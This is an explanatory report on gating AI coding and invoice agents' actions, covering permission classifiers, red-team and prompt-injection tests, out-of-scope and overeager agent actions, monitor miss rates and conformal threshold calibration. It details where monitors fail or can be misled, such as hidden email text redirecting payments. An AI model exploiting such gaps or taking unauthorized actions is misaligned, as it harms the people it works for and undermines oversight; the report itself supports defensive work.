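Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in a study of human approvers.

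The same article describes a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both the shared and held-out attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

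The held-out result is more convincing because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to those attacks. But the article gives no new false-alarm rate, so part of the improvement may come from a stricter classifier. In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded without a gate, so the classifier accounts for little of that result.

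Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a small model to decide whether to allow or block an action. The model can open files before deciding. Gomes and McPeak point out in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command like "python script.py" may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains. They tested the model on 6,122 labeled actions from about 12 hours of internal work, and on synthetic cases of rarer dangers. Whenever they changed the policy, they had to redo the labels. They also ran each case repeatedly. When the results were split, such as six allowed and four blocked, the instructions were usually too vague.

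In use, Cursor's model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. It rarely interrupts users, but Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate, so we can't tell what share of dangerous actions it blocks.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the agent's restricted workspace and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. They also found ways to mislead it in their own attack tests.

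Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI are all describing their own products, mostly on test cases they chose themselves.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Checkers did much worse in an independent test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. The requests often left it unclear whose files or jobs the agent could touch. The three products' checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, respectively, and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the authorized ones. There was no statistical evidence that the checkers could distinguish out-of-scope actions from authorized ones.

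For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor any tool output contained the rule that the agent had broken. Yang and colleagues then added a scope statement to each request, naming the environment, the owner and usually the software component that the agent could touch. On the same actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, Codex's from 92% to between 20% and 26%, and Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%. False blocks fell to 2% or 3%.

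Switching to a stronger model had no comparable effect. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block.

The scope statements were complete because they came from the benchmark's own answers. A real company's rules won't be complete, but the invoice company will probably still gain more from writing the rule "pay only the account on file, and only for invoices that match a purchase order" than from buying a better judge model.

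Codex's checker rates authorization and risk separately, and it can still approve actions that it rates as poorly authorized. In one run with the scope statements, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only medium-risk, and it approved 16 of them. It cited reversibility or limited scale in its reasons for 15 of the 16. Any gate that sorts actions by reversibility could have the same fault, so the operator has to make sure that it doesn't approve an unauthorized action because the action can be undone.

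A separate model can also score an action against written rules. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 22 "decision models", which return a probability for each question without generating text. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is building such a gate. The models checked synthetic tool calls against 23 rules, such as "permanently deletes data". With one-sentence rules, one model, Jev 1.14, detected 89.3% of violations but raised a false alarm on 30.6% of harmless actions, because each of the 23 rules added a small chance of error. Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule raised detection to 98.2% and cut false alarms to 4.8%.

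Beno used a threshold of 0.5 throughout and didn't establish whether the probabilities were calibrated.

### A model trained to score risk

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains a risk model, the Guardian, for agents that operate a phone. Its inputs are the user's goal, the current screen, the recent steps and the exact tap or text that the agent proposes. The Guardian is a model that handles both images and text, with a small added layer that outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. The action runs if the score is at or below a threshold, which CORA fits on separate labeled cases. Otherwise a second model chooses whether to abort, ask the user or have the agent reconsider.

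The Guardian learned from 1,588 labeled steps. About half of them were harmful, and errors on harmful steps counted three times as much. Training like this can teach a model to rank risks, but it inflates the numbers. For a step about which the Guardian knew nothing, the best score in training would be

(3 × 0.5)/(3 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75,

even if only 1% of steps are harmful in real use. That may be why the fitted threshold was as high as 0.952. It sounds reckless to run every action with a risk score up to 0.952, but at that setting only 2.4% of all held-out steps were both harmful and executed.

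CORA's main results are weaker than they look. On 150 harmful phone tasks, it had a "goal achievement rate" of 79.8%, compared with 44.4% for the same agent without it. Feng and colleagues' appendix defines this rate as the share of proposed actions that ran, so it doesn't measure whether the tasks succeeded. Of the actions that ran, 5.3% were harmful with CORA and 6.4% without. On MobileRisk, a benchmark from another research group, CORA caught 76% of the risky cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones. The agent alone caught 44% of the risky cases and flagged 26% of the safe ones, so CORA caught more risks largely by flagging more cases overall.

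One version of the system kept the user's original goal fixed and treated any text on the screen as evidence, never as instructions. At a threshold of 0.7, this cut harmful executed steps from 5.6% to 1.3% of all steps. Scoring the exact action instead of just the screen also helped, since "Cancel" and "Confirm Transfer" can appear on the same screen. At a threshold of 0.5, this let the gate run 86% of steps instead of 80%, with less harm.

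### Scores from the whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, predict whether an agent's run succeeded from 48 measurements, almost all taken from its token probabilities. The measurements cover how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and the number and length of the steps. To make the prediction, they use logistic regression, a simple model that weights the measurements and converts their sum into a probability. It needs only a few hundred labeled runs, and with so little data it had lower and steadier errors than the neural networks they tried.

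The table compares three scores on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE). The calibration gap is the average difference between score and success rate.

| Score | SimpleQA AUROC | SimpleQA gap | GPQA AUROC | GPQA gap | HLE AUROC | HLE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
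| Token probabilities, last step | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Whole run | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

Most of the gain is in calibration. On HLE the calibration gap almost disappears, but a successful run still scores higher than a failed one only 64% of the time, so the score is a weak basis for a gate.

A predictor fitted to one kind of task may also fail on another. The one fitted to SimpleQA worked just as well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions. On GPQA, however, its calibration gap was 0.30, compared with 0.10 for a predictor fitted to GPQA. The invoice company would therefore have to fit its own predictor.

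The method can't yet block an action in advance because it needs the complete run. An invoice agent pays near the end of its task, so the company could take the same measurements up to the proposed payment and fit a model to predict payment outcomes from them. Zhang and colleagues suggest early warnings of this kind but haven't developed them.

### Shared errors and missing facts

A separate judge may not be independent of the agent. CORA's Guardian started from the same model as the agent it checks, and Qwen Code used one model for both roles in Yang and colleagues' test. The agent and the judge may also lack the same information. In Yang and colleagues' test, missing scope statements led the agents to propose out-of-scope actions and the checkers to approve them. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the scope statements, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

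Suppose 1% of the invoice agent's payments are wrong and a judge catches 90% of errors. Then 0.1% of all payments are wrong and still go out, which is within the company's limit of 0.2% (one in 500). But if half of the wrong payments involve a forged account number that both the agent and the judge accept, the judge catches 90% of only the other half, and the share of wrong payments that go out rises to 0.55% of all payments. Comparing the account number with the one on file would prevent more of these errors than using a better judge.

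Adding a second reviewer can make decisions worse overall. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 1,215 access requests. The best one wrongly approved only one request. Requiring a second reviewer to approve as well prevented that error, but the pair also rejected 171 legitimate requests.

The type of judge also matters. In another test, a classifier built to detect harmful content let through 72 of 80 forbidden operations, because a forbidden refund looks just like a permitted one. Formatting failures also caused some blocks that looked like caution. With one answer format, a small model gave no readable verdict in at least 117 of 160 cases, and the gate blocked them all. Operators should count these blocks separately from real refusals.

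A judge may also be unable to predict what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file in the project. The paper's system, Caper, takes a snapshot, runs the command with the network switched off and shows the judge what changed. If the judge rejects the action, Caper restores the snapshot.

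With Caper, 6.7% of tasks on one benchmark ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for six other systems. On a second benchmark, where harmless-looking commands ran tools with hidden harmful code, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

The company can't try out a payment this way, but it can give the judge facts, such as the account on file. The gate should fetch these directly from the company's records, not through the agent. Facts help little without rules. Yang and colleagues tested ten judge set-ups, adding first the tool outputs and then the details of each target. Without a stated scope, the miss rate went from 58% to 62% and then 59%. With the scope stated, it fell from 9% to 2% and then 1%.

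### Few real dangers, and the price of checking

Real examples of dangerous actions are scarce. Anthropic collected 52, while the OpenAI and Beno tests used synthetic ones. Synthetic examples can show whether a judge applies a rule correctly, but they may be easier than real ones. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the synthetic leaks and 17% of the real overeager actions, although the two sets also contain different kinds of action.

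Cost and delay are minor problems for the invoice company. Jev 1.14 cost $0.46 per thousand requests, whereas a clerk would cost $4,000 for a thousand reviews, and its median response time was 120 milliseconds. CORA lengthened the average step from 20.5 to 21.4 seconds, and steps on which it intervened took 34 seconds. A payment due next week can wait half a minute, but such delays add up for a coding agent that makes thousands of calls, which is one reason auto mode reasons only about flagged actions.

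Shortening what the judge reads to save money is a bad idea. When Beno cut long actions to their first 16 kibibytes (about 16,000 characters), detection rates fell by 9 to 39 percentage points for 19 of 21 models.

### Choosing a score for each class of action

The table applies this evidence to the five classes of action. In every row, the fixed permission checks come first.

| Class of action | Example | Score to use | What a good score permits |
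|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Read an invoice | None | The action runs anyway |
| R1, restorable | Correct an open ledger entry | A score fitted to past corrections, or a judge with written rules until there are enough of them | Running without review |
| R2, compensable | Schedule a payment that costs $15 to cancel | A judge with written rules and the supplier's record | Running without review, within a set budget for fees |
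| R3, hard to recover | Correct an entry already in a tax return | A judge that lists its doubts for the reviewer | Nothing, as a person approves each one |
| R4, small and routine | Pay $80 to an account on file | A fitted score, with the judge's verdict as one input | Running without review, once outcomes support it |
| R4, all others | Pay a new account, or email a supplier | A judge, used to put the most doubtful cases first | Nothing, as a person approves each one |
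| Unclear until it runs | Run a script that updates many ledger entries | A judge that reads the effects of a trial run | Keeping the changes, if all of them can be undone |

The company can let a ledger correction run without review based on a judge's score, but it shouldn't do so based on the agent's own confidence. Before applying the 0.91 threshold to a judge's scores, the company has to compare those scores with the outcomes of its own corrections.

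## Testing a threshold on labelled cases before launch

The company has a threshold of 0.91 for ledger corrections and a judge to produce the scores, but it hasn't yet compared those scores with outcomes. To make that comparison and fit a threshold, it needs a calibration set of labeled past or test actions, separate from any data used to train the judge.

### Building the calibration set

Before launch the agent has no live record, but the company has plenty of old invoices. It can run the agent on last year's invoices with the ledger and payment tools disconnected, record what the agent proposes, and compare each proposal with what turned out to be right. The procedure has five steps:

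1. Build a separate set for each class of action. If payments make up 5% of all actions, a combined limit of 1% would still hold if 20% of payments were wrong and every ledger correction was right.
2. Pick cases at random from the kind of work the agent will do, including actions that the gate would hold.
3. Label each action by its outcome, and count a payment that skips a required phone call as wrong.
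4. Choose the permitted rate of harm before looking at any results.
5. Score every case with the exact judge and instructions that will run live, then find the most permissive threshold that meets the limit.

Labels often come from reviewers, who miss some errors. If a clerk catches only half of the wrong payments, the error rate calculated from the clerk's labels will be half the true rate. The company can still use those labels to decide whether the clerk's review is worth its cost, since that depends only on the errors the clerk catches, but it can't use them to work out how much money it is losing.

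The company can use the costs as a starting point for setting the permitted error rate. The 0.91 threshold corresponds to an error rate of 8.9%, assuming people later notice 80% of mistakes. Nobody has measured that share, so the company might permit only 5%, which would still be right if people noticed about 62%.

### A limit that holds on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method for the last step that works even if the scores are badly calibrated. Feng and colleagues use it in CORA, their gate for phone agents, to set the threshold τ on the risk score. With n labeled cases and a permitted rate α, the method picks the largest τ for which

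(number of harmful cases with a score at or below τ + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With a confidence score, the same rule picks the lowest threshold at which the harmful cases scored at or above it are few enough.

The extra 1 stands for the next action, whose label nobody knows yet. If the label were known, one could choose the most permissive threshold that kept average harm over all n + 1 cases within α. If the next action is of the same kind as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected harm at that threshold is at most α. The actual method uses the worst possible value for the unknown label, so its threshold is at least as strict, and a stricter threshold can't cause more harm.

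With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, the rule allows nine harmful executions, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 0.01. With 52 cases, the size of Anthropic's set of real overeager actions, the rule can't meet a 1% limit, because even if no harmful case would have run, (0 + 1)/53 is 1.9%. A 1% limit requires at least 99 cases, and a 0.2% limit at least 499.

### Harm per proposal and errors per execution

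The executed-harm rate is 0.9%, because nine of the 999 actions that the agent proposed were harmful and were executed. If the gate ran only 200 of those actions and sent the rest to review, the error rate among executed actions is nine in 200, or 4.5%. Feng and colleagues describe a 1% limit as keeping harm to 1% of autonomous actions, but their formula divides by all proposed actions, so it limits only the executed-harm rate.

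A gate can meet that limit by running very few actions. If it ran ten of the 999 actions and nine were harmful, it would still pass. In CORA's own test, the gate ran 90% of steps, so the rate of harmful executions was similar whether measured against all steps (2.4%) or only the steps that ran (2.7%).

The executed-harm rate predicts total damage. With 1,000 proposals a day and a 1% limit, the company should expect at most ten harmful executions a day. The error rate among executed actions shows whether skipping their review was worthwhile, so that is the rate to compare with the payment limit of one in 500.

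The method's proof doesn't apply to the error rate among executed actions, because it assumes that harm never rises as the threshold gets stricter. If the action with the highest score is wrong, the strictest threshold allows only that action, and the error rate is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can rise in this way, the method may exceed its limit by almost any amount.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, restores the guarantee by adding a penalty for instability to the error limit. The penalty grows with the number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one case is removed from the set. Suppose there are 999 cases, the limit is 1%, and removing a case moves the threshold by at most one place. Errors can then exceed the limit by about 0.2 per 100 proposals. If a fifth of proposals run, that is one percentage point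 among executed actions, so the company's guarantee would be 2% instead of 1%.

### A limit that holds with stated confidence

A guarantee that holds on average can also fail for an individual company by chance. Imagine a hundred companies that each label 499 payments and permit an executed-harm rate of 0.2%. Unknown to them, 0.4% of their agents' payments are harmful. The rule lets a company run every payment only if its labelled set contains no harmful ones, and about 14 of the hundred companies will have such a set by chance. Their gates will run every payment, so their executed-harm rate will be twice the permitted rate. The average over all hundred stays within the limit because the other 86 choose stricter thresholds.

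*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a guarantee for the individual company. The company chooses a limit and a confidence level, say 95%, and the method selects a threshold that meets the limit for at least 95% of the calibration sets the company could have drawn. The method can also directly control the error rate among executed actions.

Before looking at the labels, the company lists candidate thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive. For each in turn, it calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes and the company tries the next one. At the first failure, it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed. The table applies this to 600 invented ledger corrections, with an error-rate limit of 5%.

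| Confidence threshold | Corrections that would run | Wrong | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 120 | 1 | 0.016 | passes |
| 0.97 | 240 | 4 | 0.007 | passes |
| 0.95 | 360 | 9 | 0.014 | passes |
| 0.91 | 450 | 17 | 0.14 | fails |
| 0.85 | 520 | 30 | not calculated | not tested |

The company should launch with a threshold of 0.95. At 0.91 the observed error rate was 3.8%, which is under the limit, but if the true rate were 5%, there would still be a 14% chance of seeing a result that good. More labelled cases might well show that 0.91 is fine.

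Another reason for caution about 0.91 is that the 90 corrections scoring between 0.91 and 0.95 included eight errors, or 8.9%, the rate at which review just breaks even. The average error rate for all corrections above the threshold is lower because those with higher scores were wrong less often. A company that looks only at the average can keep lowering its threshold long after the newly admitted actions have stopped being worth the risk, so it should also check the error rate among actions just above each threshold.

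Fixing the order in advance makes it safe to try several thresholds on the same data. If the company tested all five separately and kept any that passed, it would have up to five chances to pass one that is too lax. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, would test each threshold at the 0.01 level instead of 0.05, and only the 0.97 threshold would pass. With a fixed order, the company can go wrong only by passing the first threshold that is truly too lax, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The strictest threshold must still let at least 59 actions run. With fewer, the company can't show that the error rate is below 5%, even if every action was correct.

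*LEC* (2025) describes such high-probability bounds as often overly conservative, and instead limits the error rate among accepted answers on average. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) has a similar aim, but relies on an approximation that becomes exact only as the number of cases grows. Either method could suit ledger corrections, which are numerous and easy to undo. For payments, a high-probability bound is worth the extra labelled cases it requires, because a company gets only one calibration set and may lose thousands of dollars on each error.

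### How many cases it takes

A lower error limit takes more cases to test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 500 payments are wrong, the company needs about 1,497 payments without an error. If the true error rate were 0.2%, the chance of n correct payments in a row would be 0.998 to the power n, which drops below 5% at n = 1,497.

| Limit | Cases for the guarantee on average, no harm found | Executed cases for 95% confidence, no errors | The same, with one error |
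|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.2% | 499 | 1,497 | 2,371 |

The 1,497 cases include only payments that would run at the chosen threshold. If irreversible actions are 0.8% of all actions, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, an agent has to take about 187,000 actions to produce that many irreversible ones. But an invoice agent that proposes 40 payments a day scoring above the threshold will produce enough cases in about eight working weeks, and the company can collect the outcomes while the clerk still reviews everything.

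Even a good agent may fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.1%, half of what the company permits, it has only a 22% chance of handling 1,497 payments without an error. Planning for 2,371 payments and allowing one error raises its chance of passing to 31%. Either way, the company has to set the number of payments beforehand. If it keeps adding payments until the agent passes, the test no longer provides 95% confidence. Continuous testing on live data requires other methods.

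Most companies can't launch a payments threshold with a strong guarantee, but a few hundred labelled cases are enough to start using one for ledger corrections.

### One argument, one action or a whole task

A limit on the average action can hide a problem in one part of an action. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) consider an agent paying an invoice when hidden text in an email redirects the money to another account. The payment call has several arguments, including the amount and the account. The email may legitimately supply the amount, but it should never determine the account.

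Rahman and colleagues count an argument as violated when untrusted text changes its value against the user's intent. In their test data, about 12% of arguments say where an action goes. If a gate limits violations to 1% of all arguments and every violation falls within that 12%, about 8% of the arguments that say where an action goes can be violated (0.01/0.12). Rahman and colleagues therefore use conformal risk control to set a separate threshold and limit for each role an argument can play, such as target, credential, command or content.

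Splitting the data this way leaves some roles with very few cases. For each of the six models tested, the calibration set held 145 to 531 targets, which is enough for a 1% limit, but at most 22 credentials. The smallest limit a set can meet is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of cases in the set. For credentials, this smallest limit averaged from 6.7% to 63.6% across the models. Rahman and colleagues reached 1% by pooling credentials with targets and commands, but the guarantee then applies to the pool as a whole, not to credentials alone.

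The stricter control also stopped a lot of legitimate work. In recorded attacks against the six models, it let no high-risk arguments through, while with no defense they got through in 39.7% of attacked episodes. But it interfered with 30.6% of harmless arguments. When it rejected every flagged call, agents completed 9.9% of tasks. They completed 27.2% under a simpler threshold applied to each argument, which let 2.1% of attacks succeed.

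A manager may want to know how often an agent processes a whole invoice without a mistake. Suppose an invoice takes 40 actions and each has a 0.995 chance of being right. If errors are independent and none can be repaired, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.995 to the power 40, or about 0.82, so almost one invoice in five contains an error.

But multiplying the scores for each action can overestimate or underestimate the chance that the whole task succeeds, even when every score is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues give the example of a task with two steps that both depend on the same flip of a fair coin. Each step has a 0.5 chance of success, so the product of two calibrated scores is 0.25. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task never succeeds.

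The chance that a whole task succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. In Lin and colleagues' tests on simulated household tasks, later steps were more likely to succeed when earlier ones had, so multiplying the steps' overall success rates underestimated the agents' reliability. Operators can't count on this pattern, so they have to measure how often whole tasks succeed.

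*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tests a threshold on labelled runs, treating each complete run as a single case. It combines the risk scores of a run's steps into one score, 1 minus the product of (1 − step score). Three steps with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 give 0.32, which is more than the largest of the three but less than their sum. The formula treats the steps as independent, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption, because the threshold is set from the labelled outcomes of whole runs and the combined score only has to rank those runs well.

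The steps in a run can therefore affect one another in any way, as long as the runs resemble each other. Checking whole runs also catches mistakes that don't show up in the final result, such as when the agent pays the right amount to the right account but damages a supplier's record. However, 999 invoices of 40 actions each provide only 999 cases, despite containing almost 40,000 actions. The limit again applies to accepted faulty runs as a share of all runs, so the error rate among accepted runs can exceed that limit.

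A sensible approach for the invoice company is to set thresholds by action, because the gate applies to each action, and to label a sample of whole invoices to check the result.

### When no threshold is good enough

Sometimes the search ends with no threshold that lets a useful number of actions run. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out when this has to happen. Let μ be the agent's error rate if everything ran. If μ is above the limit α, any gate that keeps errors among executed actions within α must hold back at least

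(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all actions. The formula describes a perfect score, which holds back only wrong actions. An agent that is wrong 24% of the time has to hold back at least 15.6% of its actions to meet a 10% limit. No statistical method can improve on that, so it makes sense to estimate μ from a small sample before labeling hundreds of cases.

If 2% of payments are wrong and the limit is 0.2%, the floor is low, and a company with perfect scores would have to hold back only 1.8% of payments. Real scores are far from perfect. If half of the wrong payments carry forged account numbers that the judge accepts, about 1% of the payments that run will be wrong wherever the company sets the threshold. The company then can't expect to meet its limit without reviewing every payment, and a better calibration set wouldn't help.

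Kotte tried to find thresholds for 716 combinations of language model, dataset, score and error limit (between 5% and 20%). The tasks included extracting names from text, answering factual questions and filling in structured records. Kotte found an acceptable threshold for 51 combinations with the simplest of three statistical tests and for 80, or 11%, with the most sensitive. Merging several scores into one didn't produce an acceptable threshold for any combination where single scores had failed.

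Most of these failures reflect how often the models were wrong. The open models tested, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had an average error between a third and 80% on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, which contained structured records, their average error was about 3%, and they could meet the limit without withholding any outputs. A current model that processes routine invoices is probably closer to that case. When no threshold meets the limit, the company may still be able to meet it by improving the agent or its data.

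### When live cases differ from the set

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration set. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the labelled and live cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new model, a new invoice format or a new kind of fraud breaks this condition.

Rahman and colleagues show that if 5% of live invoices are of a kind missing from the labelled set, the harm rate can rise by up to five percentage points. That increase is tolerable for some ledger corrections but far too large for payments with a limit of 0.2%. In Kotte's experiments, thresholds fitted on one dataset and applied to another exceeded the 10% error limit in 14 of 16 trials. These were hard cases, since the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new data, but nothing in the original calibration data would have revealed the problem.

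A harm rate far below the limit is also worth investigating. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when cases are independent and no scores are tied, their method's expected harm rate is close to the limit. With 1,075 cases and a limit of 5%, it should be at least 4.8%. CORA's threshold, set under the same limit, produced a rate of only 2.4%. The error was on the safe side, but it suggests that the calibration and test cases differed or that many scores were tied.

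If only the mix of cases changes, the company can reweight its labelled cases. Suppose foreign invoices were 10% of a set of 1,000 and are now 30% of the work. Each foreign case then gets a weight of 3 and each domestic one a weight of 0.78. Feng and colleagues propose the same correction for changes in which phone apps people use. The weighted set is only about as informative as 692 unweighted cases, according to a formula in Opoku and Banahene's paper: (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights). Reweighting doesn't help if foreign invoices themselves have changed.

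Similar cases make a labelled set less informative than its size suggests. Forty corrections from one long invoice may all be wrong for the same reason, so the company learns much less from them than from forty corrections from different invoices. Feng and colleagues keep all the steps of a task together when they split data into training, calibration and test sets. For payments, the company could go further and keep one case per supplier.

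Unlike live data, the pre-launch set includes outcomes for actions the gate would have held. Kotte proves that if conditions can change arbitrarily, no method that learns only from the outcomes of executed actions can guarantee the error limit, unless it stops running actions altogether.

### Simulated cases for rare payments

A company that can't wait for 1,497 payments can make up test cases by taking real old invoices, changing the account number on some, duplicating others, and seeing which ones the gate would pay. The labels are certain, because the company made the errors itself. But the company also chose the share of bad invoices, so the overall harm rate in the test is a poor guide to the rate after launch.

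In Rahman and colleagues' test data, between about 85% and 94% of the target arguments were under attack, far more than any finance department would see. That share affects the violation rate. A gate that misses 2% of attacks has a violation rate of 1.8% if 90% of cases are attacks, and 0.04% if 2% are. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring the miss rate among attacked cases alone, because that rate doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

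Planting forged invoices also greatly reduces the labeling needed. If the company plants 300 and the gate would pay none of them, the company can be 95% confident that the gate misses fewer than 1% of such forgeries. If no more than 2% of live invoices are forged, fewer than 0.02% of all invoices will be forged and paid, which is a tenth of the company's limit. This upper bound would reach the limit only if forgeries rose to 20% of invoices. The company still needs genuine invoices to measure ordinary mistakes and false alarms. If the 300 forgeries come from only ten templates, they may provide little more evidence than ten forgeries would.

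A limit set for "such forgeries" may not hold for other kinds. Rahman and colleagues fitted a threshold on attacks whose text appeared word for word in the argument, then tested it on attacks whose text didn't. Violations averaged 4.8% against a limit of 2%, and reached 60% in the worst case. Refitting the thresholds on the new attacks, with a separate one for each role, reduced violations to 0.04%, but the gate then interfered with 84% of harmless arguments because its score could hardly detect the attacks. A company that relies on planted forgeries has to keep inventing new kinds, preferably with help from someone who hasn't seen how the gate works.

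## What production history shows and what it leaves out

Once the invoice agent goes live with a threshold of 0.95 for ledger corrections, the company can draw evidence from its production history as well as from old invoices. This history records each proposed correction, its confidence score, the gate's decision and the result. Within a few months it will contain far more than the 600 labeled corrections the company started with, but most of the new entries will lack the outcome check that all 600 had.

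### What to write down

The company can't reconstruct most of these facts later, so the gate has to log them as it goes.

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Class of action, and what the class relies on | R1; change log intact | A few risky actions disappear among many harmless ones |
| Arguments, as proposed and as run | Entry 2217, $4,810 to $4,180 | Nobody can recheck the action, or tell whether the version that ran is the one a clerk approved |
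| Score and threshold in force | 0.96 against 0.95 | Nobody can work out what another threshold would have done |
| Versions of the agent, the judge and its instructions | Judge version 3 | Scores from two different judges end up in one average |
| Decision, and its probability if the gate chose at random | Ran; no random choice | Nobody can weight a random sample correctly |
| Reviewer, verdict and time taken | None | A standing rule's approval looks like a person's |
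| Outcome, and who checked it | Wrong; supplier's statement | Silence passes for success |
| Date of the action and date of discovery | March 3; April 22 | Recent work looks cleaner than it is |

The outcome field needs a separate value for "nobody has checked". If the software fills in "right" until someone complains, the error rate may look low, and the company won't be able to tell whether that reflects few errors or few checks. The discovery date also matters, because errors can take time to surface. If half of the errors that are ever found are found within 30 days, a month-old batch of payments will show only half the errors it eventually will.

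The verdict field should allow more than yes and no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approval tools that let the reviewer approve, edit or reject an action. An edit makes the best label because it records that the proposal needed changing and what the reviewer thought was right.

In their study for the Australian government, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues add that each running copy of an agent should have its own identity in the log, tied to a named owner. If three agents and a bookkeeper all post to the ledger through one shared account, the company may find a bad entry but not know whose error rate it should count toward.

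### What the company knows about each action

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 ledger corrections in a month. The gate lets 600 through without review, and a bookkeeper approves 380 of the other 400 and rejects 20.

Nobody checked the 600 corrections, so an error among them is recorded only if somebody happens to find it later. The corrections without a complaint therefore include both right ones and wrong ones that nobody has found.

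The company has the bookkeeper's opinion on both the 380 approved actions and the 20 refused ones, but only the approved ones have the same chance of a later discovery. Mistaken refusals usually come to light when the refused action is a payment, because an unpaid supplier will call. A fraudster whose invoice was refused probably won't, so the refusals people hear about are disproportionately the mistaken ones.

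A log can greatly overstate how much reviewing took place if it records automatic or poorly informed approvals as "approved by user". Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands through without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the software to approve everything, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to make a real decision.

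### Selective labels

A judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) use this example in *The Selective Labels Problem* to define selective labels, which occur when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. The cases with known outcomes therefore aren't a random sample. Lenders have the same problem because they see repayment or default only on the loans they made.

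Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback*, describe how a threshold splits cases into a disclosed region above it, where new outcomes keep arriving, and a censored region below it, where they stop. Of the company's 600 labeled corrections, 360 scored 0.95 or more and 240 scored less. After 10,000 more corrections have run, the company could in principle have 10,360 outcomes above the threshold, but it would still have only 240 below it, and no number of outcomes from above can make up for the ones missing below.

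Refitting a score on such a record can make the score worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a deliberately extreme case. Every loan applicant would repay, but the model rejects the 90% who have a certain trait. It is then retrained on the 10% it accepted, all of whom repaid, which strengthens the model's link between lacking the trait and repaying as far as its settings allow. Real records are less lopsided, but the invoice company could produce a milder version of this error if it never ran corrections on handwritten invoices and then refitted its score on the corrections it had run.

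An agent's record is better than a lender's in one way, but it leaves out more of the bad outcomes. A bank learns of nearly every default because the borrower stops paying. Nothing similar alerts the invoice company to a wrong ledger entry, so even in its disclosed region it doesn't know whether most entries are correct.

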